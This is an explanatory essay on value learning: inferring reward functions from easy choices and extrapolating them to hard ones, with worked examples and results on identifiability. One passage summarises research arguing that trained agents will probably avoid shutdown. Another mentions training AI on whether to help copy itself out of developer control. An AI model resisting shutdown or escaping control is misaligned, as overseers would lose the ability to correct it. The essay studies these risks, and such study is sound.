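# Extrapolating learned human values from easy cases to hard cases

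## Learning values from choices, and why easy cases are trusted first

Value learning is a branch of research on AI alignment, the effort to make artificial intelligence act as people want it to. Nobody has managed to write human values down as instructions, so researchers try to have a machine infer what people care about from evidence, chiefly the choices they make. The machine usually ends up with a *reward function*, also called a *value function* here, which assigns each outcome or action a number, with higher numbers meaning more valued.

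People's choices are imperfect evidence of their values because people make mistakes. Economists faced this problem long before computer scientists did. One remedy, found in both fields, is to learn values from the choices people make in easy cases, then extrapolate to hard cases. An *easy case* is a choice where people's judgment deserves trust because the choice is simple, familiar, low-stakes or uncontroversial. A *hard case* is one where their judgment doesn't deserve that trust.

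*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that preferences miss much of what human values mean, and that some values may not be comparable on a single numerical scale. Even if that is right, the problem of easy and hard cases remains, because any guide to action, numerical or not, has to cover options that nobody has judged yet.

### Inferring a reward function

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) used the example of a person, here called Alice, looking for somewhere to eat. Her neighbourhood has a vegetarian cafe and a donut chain, and over three outings she ends up at the donut store twice and the cafe once. What does she prefer?

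An algorithm can answer in three steps. It starts with a list of candidate reward functions, each assigning a value to donuts and a value to the cafe. It then needs a model of how values lead to choices. The usual model is noisy rationality, in which Alice picks an option with probability proportional to e^(αU), where U is the option's value to her and α measures how reliably she picks the better one. Finally, it calculates how probable the observed outings are under each candidate and shifts its confidence toward the candidates that fit best. If each outing were a plain choice between two places, the best fit would have Alice prefer donuts, making her exactly twice as likely to choose the donut store as the cafe. This happens when α times the difference in value equals ln 2, or about 0.69.

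But perhaps Alice gives in to temptation. Many people discount the future hyperbolically, so they value a reward much more once it is close. Such a person prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, yet takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow. Alice may set out for the cafe, pass the donut store on the way, and turn in. When Evans and colleagues had their algorithm allow for this possibility, it gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the cafe, which she had reached only once. That is only slightly above even, but it reverses the earlier conclusion about the same outings by changing only the assumption about Alice's mistakes.

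False beliefs can also explain a choice. A person who takes a long route to the cafe might be avoiding the donut store, or might have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed. People weigh such explanations without much trouble. In one of the experiments, 120 subjects who had seen the walker go to the cafe on earlier days rated possible reasons for a walk like Alice's, and they rated temptation highest.

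### The same behaviour fits opposite values

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this ambiguity is total. They split a person into a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns rewards into behaviour and includes all her biases and mistakes. The person's *policy* π is what she would do in every situation, so p(R) = π. They assume the observer already knows π perfectly, so watching her further would add nothing.

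Even so, every reward function fits. For any R at all, some planner produces exactly the observed behaviour from it. The proof takes a line: let the planner ignore its input and output π regardless. Three pairs show how bad this is. Applied to Alice, they are:

- She is perfectly rational. Her reward function gives 1 to whatever she in fact does in each situation and 0 to everything else, and she maximizes it without fail.
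- She always errs. Her reward function gives −1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else, and she picks the worst option every time.
- She wants nothing. Her reward is 0 everywhere, and she acts as she does for no reason.

All three descriptions predict the same walks and lunches. A machine trying to serve Alice would help her carry on as she is under the first description, work to stop her under the second, and have nothing to do under the third. Armstrong and Mindermann also carry over a bound on the possible damage. Whatever policy the machine follows, there is some reward function under which it falls short of the best achievable result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

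A preference for simpler explanations does not rule out these silly descriptions. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. For any pair that fits the behaviour, applying p to R gives π, so the pair's description can't be much shorter than that of π. Each of the silly pairs consists of π plus a few short operations, so its description is close to the minimum length. The argument requires a programming language in which those operations are short, because one could rig a language so that the sensible pair had the code "0".

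Reversing the signs causes an even bigger problem. If the sensible pair is (p, R), we can define a new planner −p that treats any reward function the way p would treat its negative. Then −p applied to −R gives p(R), which is π. So there is another account of Alice, about as long as the correct one, in which all her values are exactly reversed.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove these points, but they only conjecture that the sensible account is longer than the silly ones. They argue that it would have to contain a great deal of detail about human bias. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what those people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include that difference. It would also have to settle what counts as rational, though people disagree about this and, in a study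 of a well-known puzzle about gambles, some subjects changed their minds about the rational answer after hearing an argument. The case for the conjecture is plausible, though far from a proof. Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity would still give little reason to choose between the sensible account and the reversed one, because any short route from behaviour to the first would make the second nearly as short.

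Opposite values can also explain the same choice when the planning is sensible in both cases. Suppose a poker player holding a full house calls a bet. She may want the money and have worked out that her opponent probably has the weaker hand. Or she may want her opponent to win, because she hopes to charm him, and have judged from his confidence that he holds the one hand that beats hers. Armstrong and Mindermann note that examining her reasoning could separate the two explanations, provided one knew what its parts stood for.

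### Trusting the easy choices

A *normative assumption* breaks the tie. It is a premise about which behaviour reveals values, and the behaviour itself cannot establish it. People use such premises constantly. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) gives the example that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. Other premises rank values (moral ones above matters of taste, say) or describe how preferences should extend to new situations. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that nobody can learn human values from raw behaviour alone. Learning them requires at least a few labels, meaning examples marked with the right answer, which the normative assumptions provide.

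One way to infer values from choices is to describe people's mistakes and correct for them. Köszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, do this with coin flips. After six heads in a row, a person asks for blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads. After six tails, she asks for the reverse. If she wrongly believes that a streak makes the other side more likely, both requests are attempts to get blueberries, so she prefers them to huckleberries.

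This works when somebody has identified the mistake. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, doubts that it scales. He thinks that describing all the ways people fail to pursue their goals rationally is probably no easier than writing down a complete model of human behaviour. In his view, predicting people more accurately does not help either, because a perfect prediction includes their errors.

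Trusting only easy choices requires knowing where mistakes are rare, but not what form they take elsewhere. Köszegi and Rabin expect a good theory of mistakes to include assumptions of this kind, because circumstances without mistakes reveal preferences most directly. The planner is close to rational in those circumstances, and once the planner is known, one can infer a good deal about the reward from behaviour.

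Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, contrast two choices. A ten-year-old who picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla reveals a real preference, and the shop should respect it. But a worker who puts all her retirement savings into her employer's stock may be revealing confusion about risk. They list five signs that a choice may not reveal a real preference: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and trade-offs between the present and the future.

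There is good evidence for the first of these. At four companies that changed the default in their retirement plans, between 25% and 43% of new employees were enrolled after six months when they had to opt in, compared with 86% to 96% when they were enrolled unless they opted out. It is very unlikely that the change in default altered the workers' views about old age. The case for experience rests on feedback. People who pay a late fee on a credit card learn to pay on time, but a middle-aged worker gets no similar feedback on whether she is saving enough.

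This evidence shows that some hard choices are unreliable, but it doesn't show that easy ones are reliable. Alice's donut is a simple, familiar, low-stakes purchase, and it may still be a mistake. Beshears and colleagues would catch it under their last warning sign, so "easy" has to mean more than "small and everyday". Even a choice made without error needs some interpretation. Köszegi and Rabin imagine a person who always picks cake over a painful death when offered both, but who would be happiest if someone imposed the death on her without asking. Her choices can never rule this out. Everyone rightly rejects the idea, but they do so by making an assumption about what her choices mean for situations in which she has no choice.

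With those reservations, the assumption gives cleaner labels. A learner trained on ice cream choices but not retirement accounts has fewer errors to mistake for values. But it then has no labels for retirement accounts, where people need more help than they do with ice cream. Christiano similarly argues that inferring goals from behaviour can work for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or setting good policies. Those are also the tasks where a machine that only matched human judgment would be least useful.

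### Four senses of "hard"

A case can be hard because it is difficult to check. When a thirty-year-old decides how much to save for old age, the *ground truth*, the correct answer to compare her decision with, won't be known for forty years, if ever. Outside observers can't check her decision any better. As Beshears and colleagues point out, a household that saves little may care little about the future, or may care a great deal and have underestimated its medical bills.

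A definition that works in familiar cases can fail in unfamiliar ones. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) uses the definition of death as an example. For most of history, people were right to say that someone died when their heart stopped, because everything else about death always followed. Then surgeons learned to stop a heart and replace it, and a police robot using the old definition would have arrested them for killing their patients.

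High-stakes cases are hard because mistakes can do serious harm. Employees of Enron and WorldCom who held their retirement savings in company stock lost those savings when the companies went bankrupt. An error rate that nobody would mind in choosing ice cream is intolerable in choosing how to invest for retirement.

The last group is contested cases, in which informed people disagree about the answer itself. One example is how much weight to give people in the distant future. The Stern report on climate change discounted their welfare by 0.1% a year, while households' saving habits imply a rate of about 5%. Over a century, a harm keeps about 90% of its weight at the first rate and less than 1% at the second. Anyone can check this arithmetic, but it doesn't settle which rate is right.

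These senses of "hard" often coincide, as they do in most large policy decisions, but not always. When a parent pulls a child out of the path of a car, the child's life is at stake, yet the situation is familiar, easy to check and beyond dispute. So success with one kind of hardness is weak evidence of success with another. A machine that learns from short sums and then gets long ones right has handled answers that are difficult to check, but none that people dispute.

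### Beyond the training distribution

A system's *training distribution* is the range and frequency of cases it learned from, and cases unlike those are *out-of-distribution*. If the labels come only from easy cases, the hard ones are out-of-distribution by design. *Value extrapolation* means extending values learned in one range of situations to situations outside it. Sometimes there is one clear way to extend an idea to a new setting, and sometimes there are several. Stuart Armstrong, who has worked on a method for generating these alternatives, gave the example of temperature in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. The everyday notion split into a quantity in physics and a fact about how warm people feel.

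Data *underdetermine* the reward function when several reward functions fit them equally well. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) observe in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that this ambiguity can persist even with unlimited data, and that it is harmless as long as all the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same result in use. But reward functions that match on choices about ice cream may well differ on retirement or the definition of death. If a machine learns what people value only from the choices they make well, what determines how it will judge the cases they find hard, and what would give anyone good reason to trust those judgments?

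## Why many value functions fit the easy choices and disagree on the hard ones

Labels on easy choices do not settle how a machine will judge hard ones. The argument for this has four premises:

1. The learner gets labels only for easy choices.
2. More than one value function fits those labels, and these functions fit them equally well.
3. Some of the functions that fit give different answers to hard choices.
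4. Labels can favour one function over another only if one of the two fits them better.

The labels therefore provide no basis for choosing among these functions' answers to the hard choices. If the learner answers anyway, its answer depends on its *inductive bias*, which is whatever makes it choose one rule over others that fit the data equally well. Getting every easy choice right does not show that this bias is good.

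People may acquire their own concepts this way. In *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, Scott Alexander (2018) imagines a child who learns the word "happy" from clear examples, such as a millionaire with a loving family and a prisoner in chronic pain. Those examples don't settle what the word measures. Scandinavian countries come out happiest when people rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when people report positive emotions, and African countries when people rate how meaningful their lives are. Two people who learned from the same examples could agree that Costa Rica is happier than North Korea, and agree on almost everything else, but disagree about whether Costa Rica is happier than Finland. Alexander thinks moral theories have the same problem. Stealing from the poor is wrong under nearly all of them, but following them to extremes would lead to very different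 worlds.

### Three functions and two hard choices

Suppose outcomes differ only in happiness h and autonomy a, each scored from 0 to 10, and write (6,5) for happiness 6 and autonomy 5. A choice is easy if one option is better on both, and hard, in the sense of contested, if getting more of one means giving up some of the other.

Here are three candidate value functions. The sum h+a counts happiness and autonomy equally. The function min(h,a) scores an outcome by whichever of the two is lower. The weighted sum h+0.1a counts a point of happiness ten times as much as a point of autonomy.

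| Choice | h+a | min(h,a) | h+0.1a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: (6,6) or (4,5) | 12 to 9: (6,6) | 6 to 4: (6,6) | 6.6 to 4.5: (6,6) |
| Easy: (7,5) or (6,4) | 12 to 10: (7,5) | 5 to 4: (7,5) | 7.5 to 6.4: (7,5) |
| Hard: (10,1) or (5,5) | 11 to 10: (10,1) | 1 to 5: (5,5) | 10.1 to 5.5: (10,1) |
| Hard: (4,9) or (5,5) | 13 to 10: (4,9) | 4 to 5: (5,5) | 4.9 to 5.5: (5,5) |

All three functions fit every possible easy choice because they rise whenever both scores rise. Any other function with this property fits them too. One of these, 0.1h+a, gives (5,5) for the first hard choice and (4,9) for the second, the only pair of answers missing from the table. Every possible combination of answers to the two hard choices therefore comes from some function that fits all the easy ones.

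Easy choices do rule out some functions. The sign-reversed values that Armstrong and Mindermann worried about, here −(h+a), give the wrong choice in the first row. A learner can tell from easy choices that happiness and autonomy are both good, but not how much of one is worth giving up for the other.

Using the wrong value function can lead to a bad outcome. The outcome (10,1) scores 10.1 out of a possible 11 on h+0.1a, but only 1 out of 10 on min(h,a). Alexander notices the same thing about moral theories. The person with the strongest arm usually has a good grip too, but the best possible world according to one moral theory may be abominable according to another.

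Easy choices also become rarer as more features matter. Bliemer, Rose and Chorus (2017), in *Detecting dominance in stated choice data*, counted how often one of two travel routes is at least as good as the other on every feature. With three possible levels for each feature, this happens in 77.8% of choices between routes with two features and 38.3% with four. With ten independent features and no ties, one of two random outcomes beats the other on all ten in 1 of 512 comparisons on average.

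### Why more easy choices do not help

Under Bayes' rule, evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses by multiplying them by the ratio of the probabilities that the hypotheses gave to the evidence. If people get easy choices right 99% of the time, whichever function describes their values, then all three functions give each correct label a probability of 0.99. The ratio between any two of them is therefore 1, so each label leaves the odds unchanged. If a learner starts with odds of 3 to 1 for h+a over min(h,a), the odds will still be 3 to 1 after a million easy choices.

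One trusted answer to a hard choice narrows down the functions much more. Suppose the three functions start out equally likely, and someone whose judgment deserves complete trust picks (5,5) over (10,1). Her choice rules out h+a and h+0.1a. If she had picked (10,1), that would have ruled out min(h,a), and her answer to the other hard choice would have shown which of the remaining two was right.

People's answers to hard choices can't be fully trusted. If those answers are right 95% of the time, her picking (5,5) raises the probability that min(h,a) is the right value function from 33% to 90%. If they are right 60% of the time, it rises only to 43%. Asking more people would make up for these errors if they were independent, but people often make the same mistake, as the workers who stayed with their employers' default retirement plans did.

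*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) studies something close to a learner with no inductive bias. It defines a *training-compatible goal set*, which contains every reward function under which a trained agent's actions were the best available in all the situations it met in training. A function stays in the set if its rewards are swapped among situations the agent never met. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent is equally likely to acquire any function in the set, and that it then faces a new situation in which it can shut down or carry on. Under some further simplifying assumptions, they prove that it will probably carry on.

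The proof is a counting argument. An agent can collect the reward for shutting down only once, but it can return to some other states repeatedly. If shutting down is best under a function, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of those states gives a function that fits the training equally well but makes carrying on best. The more such states there are, the larger the majority of functions that favour carrying on. Real training surely does not pick goals at random, so the theorem does not predict what a trained agent will do. But it does mean that removing a learner's bias would not make the learner neutral about hard cases.

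### What people's mistakes might reveal

The calculation above assumed that people make mistakes equally often on all easy choices, which may be false. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) describes people's tendency to err more when two things are closer together as perhaps one of the most robust facts in psychology. It holds for judging which light is brighter, and also for matters of taste such as favourite colours. If it also holds for easy choices between outcomes, the frequency of mistakes indicates how far apart the options are in value.

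That would be enough to tell the three functions apart. In the choice between (9,6) and (4,5) and the choice between (6,9) and (5,4), the gap in value is 6 under h+a and 2 under min(h,a). Under h+0.1a, the gap is 5.1 in the first choice and 1.5 in the second. In the noisy-rationality model from the previous section, the odds of picking the better option are e^(α × gap). With α set to 1, h+0.1a predicts mistakes 0.6% of the time in the first choice and 18% in the second, while each of the other functions predicts the same rate for both. Replacing (9,6) with (6,6) in the first choice separates h+a from min(h,a), because the gap shrinks from 6 to 3 under h+a but stays at 2 under min(h,a). If this model of error is right, the functions do not fit the easy labels equally well, and the argument's second premise is false.

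The model may be wrong about easy choices in particular. In *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, Shubatt and Yang (2024) propose that trade-offs make choices difficult. In their model, the error rate depends on the gap in value divided by the sum of the absolute differences in value on each feature. If one option is better on every feature, nothing cancels out, and the ratio is 1 however big the gap is. For example, under any weighted sum h+wa, the gap between (6,6) and (4,5) is 2+w, and the differences also add up to 2+w. Every easy choice then has the same error rate for every w, so mistakes on easy choices carry no information about the weight.

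Shubatt and Yang tested this by having people choose phone plans for an imaginary customer with known usage, so that the cheaper plan was the right answer. In twelve problems where one plan was better on every feature, people chose wrongly 4.53% of the time. In thirteen problems with trade-offs, which some rival formulas predicted would be easier, they chose wrongly 12.28% of the time. They also checked whether error rates were the same across all problems without trade-offs. They found no significant exceptions among 38 phone-plan problems and 51 problems about delayed payments, but 18.65% of 1,780 lottery problems deviated. The lack of exceptions is weak evidence because, with roughly 37 answers to each problem, an error rate of 5% means about two mistakes, too few to distinguish it from 2% or 10%.

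A survey that Bliemer and colleagues describe is also evidence against using a single α for all choices. When the analysts fitted a separate α to each question, it was much larger for the question in which one option was better in every respect.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues point out that choices alone can't show which model of error is right, and that assuming the wrong one can reverse a conclusion about preferences. Suppose a person's feelings fluctuate, so that x seems better than y by 1 point on 80% of occasions and y seems better than x by 6 points on the other 20%. She picks x 80% of the time, but y is worth 0.4 points more to her on average.

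Alós-Ferrer and colleagues propose recording how long people take to choose, assuming that they decide faster when the gap in value is larger. This person's rare choices of y would be suspiciously quick. If errors are also symmetric, response times could settle a hard choice using only easy ones. The outcome (6,10) beats both (4,9) and (5,5) on both features. If people take longer to choose it over (4,9) than over (5,5), then (4,9) must be closer to it in value, and so better than (5,5). *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) reports that response times add the most information when preferences are strong, which is encouraging for learning from easy choices.

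But if Shubatt and Yang are right, people will find both comparisons with (6,10) equally easy, and the method will return nothing. Response times also depend on how fast a person reads and how complicated the question is. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) deal with this in *ResponseRank* by comparing times only within similar groups, such as one person's answers. In simulations, their method matched the standard method's performance using 61% to 83% of the data. But they assumed that larger gaps mean faster answers when they simulated the times, so the result does not show whether real people behave that way on easy choices. Inferring values from mistakes or delays therefore still requires a model of human error, which trusting easy cases was meant to avoid.

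### Preferring the simplest function

Another way to choose among the functions is to take the simplest one that fits, which excludes many arbitrary ones. Suppose scores are whole numbers, and a function equals h+a except that it values (10,1) at 9.5 instead of 11. It still fits every easy choice, since the best outcome that (10,1) beats on both features is (9,0), worth 9. But it reverses the choice between (10,1) and (5,5). The exception makes this function longer to write down than h+a in almost any notation.

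Simplicity helps much less with the original three functions, because their ranking by simplicity depends on the language used to write them. If we score autonomy from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 10 and call the new score b, h+0.1a becomes h+b and h+a becomes h+10b. The function that nearly ignores autonomy is now the simpler of the two, even though the outcomes and people's values haven't changed. If the language instead records each outcome by its lower and higher scores, min(h,a) takes a single symbol.

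This matters little in most prediction problems, because changing the language adds at most a fixed amount to the length of any description, and enough data will outweigh that. A function that needs ten extra bits might start at odds of 1 to 1,024, but a few dozen informative observations can reverse those odds. Easy choices can't change the odds between functions that fit them equally well, however many the learner sees. Preferring simplicity therefore works only if the learner's language happens to make people's real values simple. For a neural network, that language consists of the concepts it has already learned.

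### Relying on concepts from pretraining

Language models learn most of their concepts in *pretraining*, the first stage of training, from a very large body of text. That text includes a great deal about happiness, freedom and what to do when they conflict. A pretrained model may therefore already have a good concept of human values, and the easy labels would only have to identify it. This is the most promising of the replies, because the text contains evidence about hard cases and the labels don't. It works only if the labels pick out the right concept from the many in the text.

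Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, show that a reward model's values can depend on the model it was built from. Developers train reward models to score outputs, usually from human comparisons, and use them to train other models. The researchers trained reward models on the same data with the same settings, starting from either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Each reward model then scored every item in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based model ranked words about individual achievement and freedom higher than the Gemma-based model did, and ranked words about love and relationships lower.

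With about 77,000 human comparisons, the difference shrank during the first third of training and then stopped shrinking. With about 100,000 comparisons from another dataset, it mostly disappeared. But models based on a third family, Qwen, still differed from models based on the other two after 100,000 comparisons. Two reward models from other developers differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, though their training method may have preserved more of the original models.

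The same labels produced different values because the models had learned different things beforehand. The labels also had some effect, as expected, since they weren't limited to easy choices. One-word answers are a narrow test, and there may be no correct ranking of love and freedom. But anyone who relies on pretraining still has to say which pretrained model to use and why.

### Varying the features separately

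The easy choices may have been poorly selected. If happiness and autonomy always rise together, a learner can't tell how much each contributes. The obvious remedy is to vary one at a time, for example by asking people to choose between (8,5) and (6,5), where only happiness differs. (8,5) scores higher under h+a and h+0.1a, but both options score 5 under min(h,a), so a clear preference for (8,5) counts against min(h,a).

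Changing one feature at a time can't reveal the weight on autonomy, though. That requires a trade-off, and some trade-offs are lopsided enough to be easy. Most people would presumably give up one point of happiness for seven of autonomy, choosing (4,9) over (5,2). The function h+0.1a scores these options 4.9 and 5.2, so it gets this choice wrong. In general, a weighted sum h+wa fits this choice only if w is more than 1/7. A lopsided choice in the other direction, (9,4) over (3,5), requires w to be less than 6.

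This helps, but it leaves both hard choices open. A weighted sum puts (10,1) above (5,5) when w is below 1.25, and puts (4,9) above (5,5) when w is above 0.25. Both thresholds lie within the remaining range of 1/7 to 6. Additional lopsided choices would narrow that range until people stopped agreeing on the answers, which is where the hard choices begin. The right function also may not be a weighted sum. The function min(h,a)+0.01(h+a), which adds a small bonus to the lower score, fits every choice in the last two paragraphs and still gives the same answers as min(h,a) to both hard choices.

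Researchers who survey travellers take this approach further. According to Bliemer and colleagues, these researchers usually delete any question in which one option is better on everything, because they expect to learn nothing from it. Some include such a question only to catch people who aren't paying attention. Bliemer and colleagues design surveys in which every question forces a trade-off. This is the opposite of learning only from easy choices, and it makes sense because the researchers are willing to trust travellers' trade-offs between minutes and dollars.

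*Broadening the training set for alignment* recommends also training AI systems on unusual, high-stakes decisions, such as whether to help a user copy the system out of its developer's control, and varying the irrelevant details. The essay compares this to teaching a network to recognise forks. If all the forks in training have three to five tines, the network may well fail on a fork with two or six, and the remedy is to add such forks to the training set. Broader training brings hard cases closer to the training distribution, but somebody has to know the right answers for the added cases and which features to vary. For example, if nobody thinks to vary whether happiness comes from a drug, the labels won't show whether that matters.

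### Keeping several functions and acting cautiously

A learner could also keep a set of value functions instead of trying to find the one right function, as a reader suggests in a comment on Alexander's essay. The learner would scale the functions so that they roughly agree in ordinary cases, then choose the option whose lowest score across the set is highest.

To try this on the example, scale each function so that the best outcome, (10,10), scores 1. The outcome (5,5) then scores 0.5 on all three. The outcome (10,1) scores 0.55 on h+a, 0.10 on min(h,a) and 0.92 on h+0.1a, so its lowest score is 0.10. The lowest score for (4,9) is 0.40. The rule therefore picks (5,5) over each of them, and so avoids outcomes that score very low on any of the three functions.

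However, min(h,a) gives exactly the same answers. After scaling, the other two functions are averages of happiness and autonomy, and an average is never below the lower of the two numbers, so the cautious rule matches min(h,a) for every possible outcome. The rule therefore adopts one side of the disagreement instead of handling it neutrally. Without min(h,a) in the set, it would prefer (10,1) to (5,5), by 0.55 to 0.50. Its protection also depends on the set containing the right function. Alexander suspects that there may be no such function, since every moral theory conflicts with his intuitions once it is taken far enough.

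A stricter form of caution is to act only when all the functions that fit agree, and otherwise leave the decision to people. This is safe if waiting does no harm, but it gives up on extrapolation. In any choice with a trade-off, some functions that fit every easy choice favour one option and some favour the other, so the machine would act only in easy cases. For it to act in hard cases, someone has to narrow the set of functions. If the set contains only weighted sums with w between 0.5 and 1, all of them favour (10,1) and (4,9) over (5,5), and the machine can act on both hard choices. But those limits on w are a judgment about how to trade happiness against autonomy, which can't be learned from choices where one option is better on both.

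## What theorems say about choice data and new situations

Choosing between two outcomes scored for happiness and autonomy is about as simple as a choice can be. Most important decisions lead to further decisions, and chance affects what happens in between. Computer scientists have proved theorems about what such decisions reveal about a person's reward function, and about when those conclusions still hold in a new situation.

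Most of these theorems model decisions as a *Markov decision process*, which has a set of states, a set of actions, and *dynamics*, the probabilities of where each action leads. The dynamics depend only on the current state and action, not on how the person got there. Each step from one state to the next brings a reward, and a reward t steps away counts for γ^t of its full value, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. When Alice walks to lunch, the states are street corners and restaurants, the actions are the directions she can take, and the dynamics include her chance of getting a table. The best policy has the highest expected total discounted reward.

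### What different kinds of data leave hidden

Skalse and colleagues asked which changes to a reward function cannot be detected from a given kind of data, even an unlimited amount of it.

One such change, *potential shaping*, moves reward between earlier and later steps. It assigns every state s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for going from s to s′. If γ is 0.9, and Φ is 10 on the street with the donut store and 0 elsewhere, Alice gets an extra 9 for entering the street and loses 10 for leaving it on the next step. That loss, discounted to the time she enters, is 9, so the two cancel and the same routes remain best.

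Another change moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average. Suppose Alice can queue at the cafe, with a 50% chance of a table, or go home, which is worth 4 to her. If a table is worth 10 and queuing for nothing is worth 0, she queues, because queuing is worth 5 on average. She makes the same choice if those two values are swapped, because the average is still 5.

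The table gives the main results. A *trajectory* is a sequence of states and actions.

| Unlimited data of this kind | Changes to the reward function that leave the data the same |
|---|---|
| Perfect behaviour in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
| Noisily rational behaviour in every state | Potential shaping, and moving reward between possible results |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping that shifts every total equally, and changes to steps that nobody can reach |
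| Noisy comparisons of any two pieces of trajectories | Only changes to impossible steps |

Perfect behaviour reveals the least about a person's values because it shows which action is best but not by how much. Comparisons reveal more because they separate the different results that one action can have by chance. For example, someone who compares queuing and getting a table with queuing and getting nothing shows which she prefers. As with behaviour, noisy comparisons reveal more than error-free ones because mistakes indicate how large the gap in value is. Skalse and colleagues warn that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise.

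These results also assume that people compare trajectories by adding up the rewards in each. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) dispute this in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. They imagine two clips of a car near a brick wall. In the first, the car speeds toward the wall, but the clip ends before it hits. In the second, the car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward, but most people would surely prefer the second.

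Knox and colleagues propose that people judge each clip by how far it falls short of the best available decisions, rather than by its total reward. They prove that unlimited comparisons of this kind identify a reward function with the same best policies as the true one, while comparisons of total reward can fail to do so. For example, if both clips always have the same length, adding 2 to the reward for every step doesn't change how their totals compare. But it can turn a penalty of 1 per step into a reward of 1, which gives a policy that should finish quickly a reason never to finish.

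Their model also predicted real people's preferences better in an experiment with a simple computer task. But it assumes that people can recognise the best decisions, which Knox and colleagues expect to be less true where people lack expertise. So the model is probably least accurate in cases that are hard to check.

### When the environment changes

Most of these ambiguities do not affect the best policy in the environment that produced the data, but they can once the dynamics change.

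Suppose the cafe adds tables, and Alice's chance of getting one rises from 50% to 90%. Two reward functions that both fit everything she did before now imply different choices. If she values a table at 10 and queuing for nothing at 0, queuing is worth 9, and she should queue. If those values are reversed, queuing is worth 1, and she should go home.

Skalse and colleagues consider actions whose possible results have different probabilities in the new environment than in the old one. They prove that for any set of average rewards assigned to these actions in the new environment, some reward function produces those averages there and still matches the true function's averages in the old environment. Data that can't distinguish such a function from the true one therefore place no limit on these actions' average rewards in the new environment.

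The theorem applies to small changes in the dynamics as well as large ones, but only because it allows rewards of any size. If Alice's chance of a table rises from 50% to 51%, a reward function can make queuing worth 0 only by assigning −245 to getting a table and 255 to getting none. If rewards have to lie between 0 and 10, queuing is worth between 4.9 and 5.1 whichever reward function is right, and she should still queue. Limiting the size of rewards therefore protects well against small changes. It protects very little if her chance rises to 90%, because queuing could then be worth anything from 1 to 9. The theorem also requires the reward to depend on where an action leads, not just on the action and the state.

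Extrapolating to new states is harder than extrapolating to new probabilities. Skalse and colleagues point out that if the two environments have very different reachable states, no guarantee is possible, and the learned reward depends mostly on the learner's inductive bias. A learner faces this problem when its data cover only easy cases and the hard cases involve states that nobody has visited.

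### Watching people in several environments

Watching Alice at both sets of odds solves the cafe problem. If her behaviour shows that queuing is worth 5 to her at a 50% chance of a table and 9 at a 90% chance, the only values that fit are 10 for getting a table and 0 for not getting one.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when this remedy succeeds. (*Inverse reinforcement learning* means inferring a reward function from behaviour.) They assume noisily rational experts who share one reward function but act in environments with different dynamics. With n states, one expert's behaviour leaves n unknowns, the long-run value of each state, so two experts leave 2n. Because the experts share a reward function, each combination of state and action gives one equation relating these unknowns.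 If the equations leave only one unknown free, they determine the reward function up to an added constant, which never affects behaviour. Equivalently, a certain matrix built from the dynamics must have rank 2n − 1.

This condition is often easy to meet. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random examples with 18 states and 5 actions, and all of them met it. So did two versions of a 100-square grid, one where 20% of moves went to a random neighbouring square and one where 40% did.

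Some ambiguities remain no matter how many experts the learner watches. Alice may love sunshine, but she can't affect the weather, so adding a reward for sunny days leaves her best actions unchanged in every environment. Her behaviour therefore can't reveal how much she values sunny days, which matters only once somebody gains the power to change the weather.

Even then, the data may be good enough for a particular new environment. Rolland and colleagues prove that data from two environments carry over to a third exactly when watching an expert in the third would not narrow down the reward function any further. Checking this requires knowing the third environment's dynamics, but not observing anyone's choices in it. In a model of a firm deciding how much to invest, random shocks to productivity had a standard deviation of 0.02 in one environment and 0.04 in another. The data did not identify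 the reward function, because the firm can't affect the shocks. But the data did determine the best policy for a standard deviation of 0.6, far outside the observed range.

A guarantee for all possible dynamics requires more. In *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) prove that the reward function must be known up to a constant. They also show that a single expert leaves potential shaping as the only ambiguity because such theorems assume a particular form of noise. With other forms of noise, or when the expert has to obey safety limits, more of the reward function can remain ambiguous.

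These are the most encouraging results for learning from easy cases. They assume that someone acts well in each observed environment, and people do act well in easy environments. Easy data can therefore be enough if the easy environments differ in the right ways and somebody knows the dynamics of the hard ones. This could work for some unfamiliar cases, but it works much less well for contested ones, where people may agree about what will happen but disagree about how good it would be.

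### Letting the learner choose, and counting its mistakes

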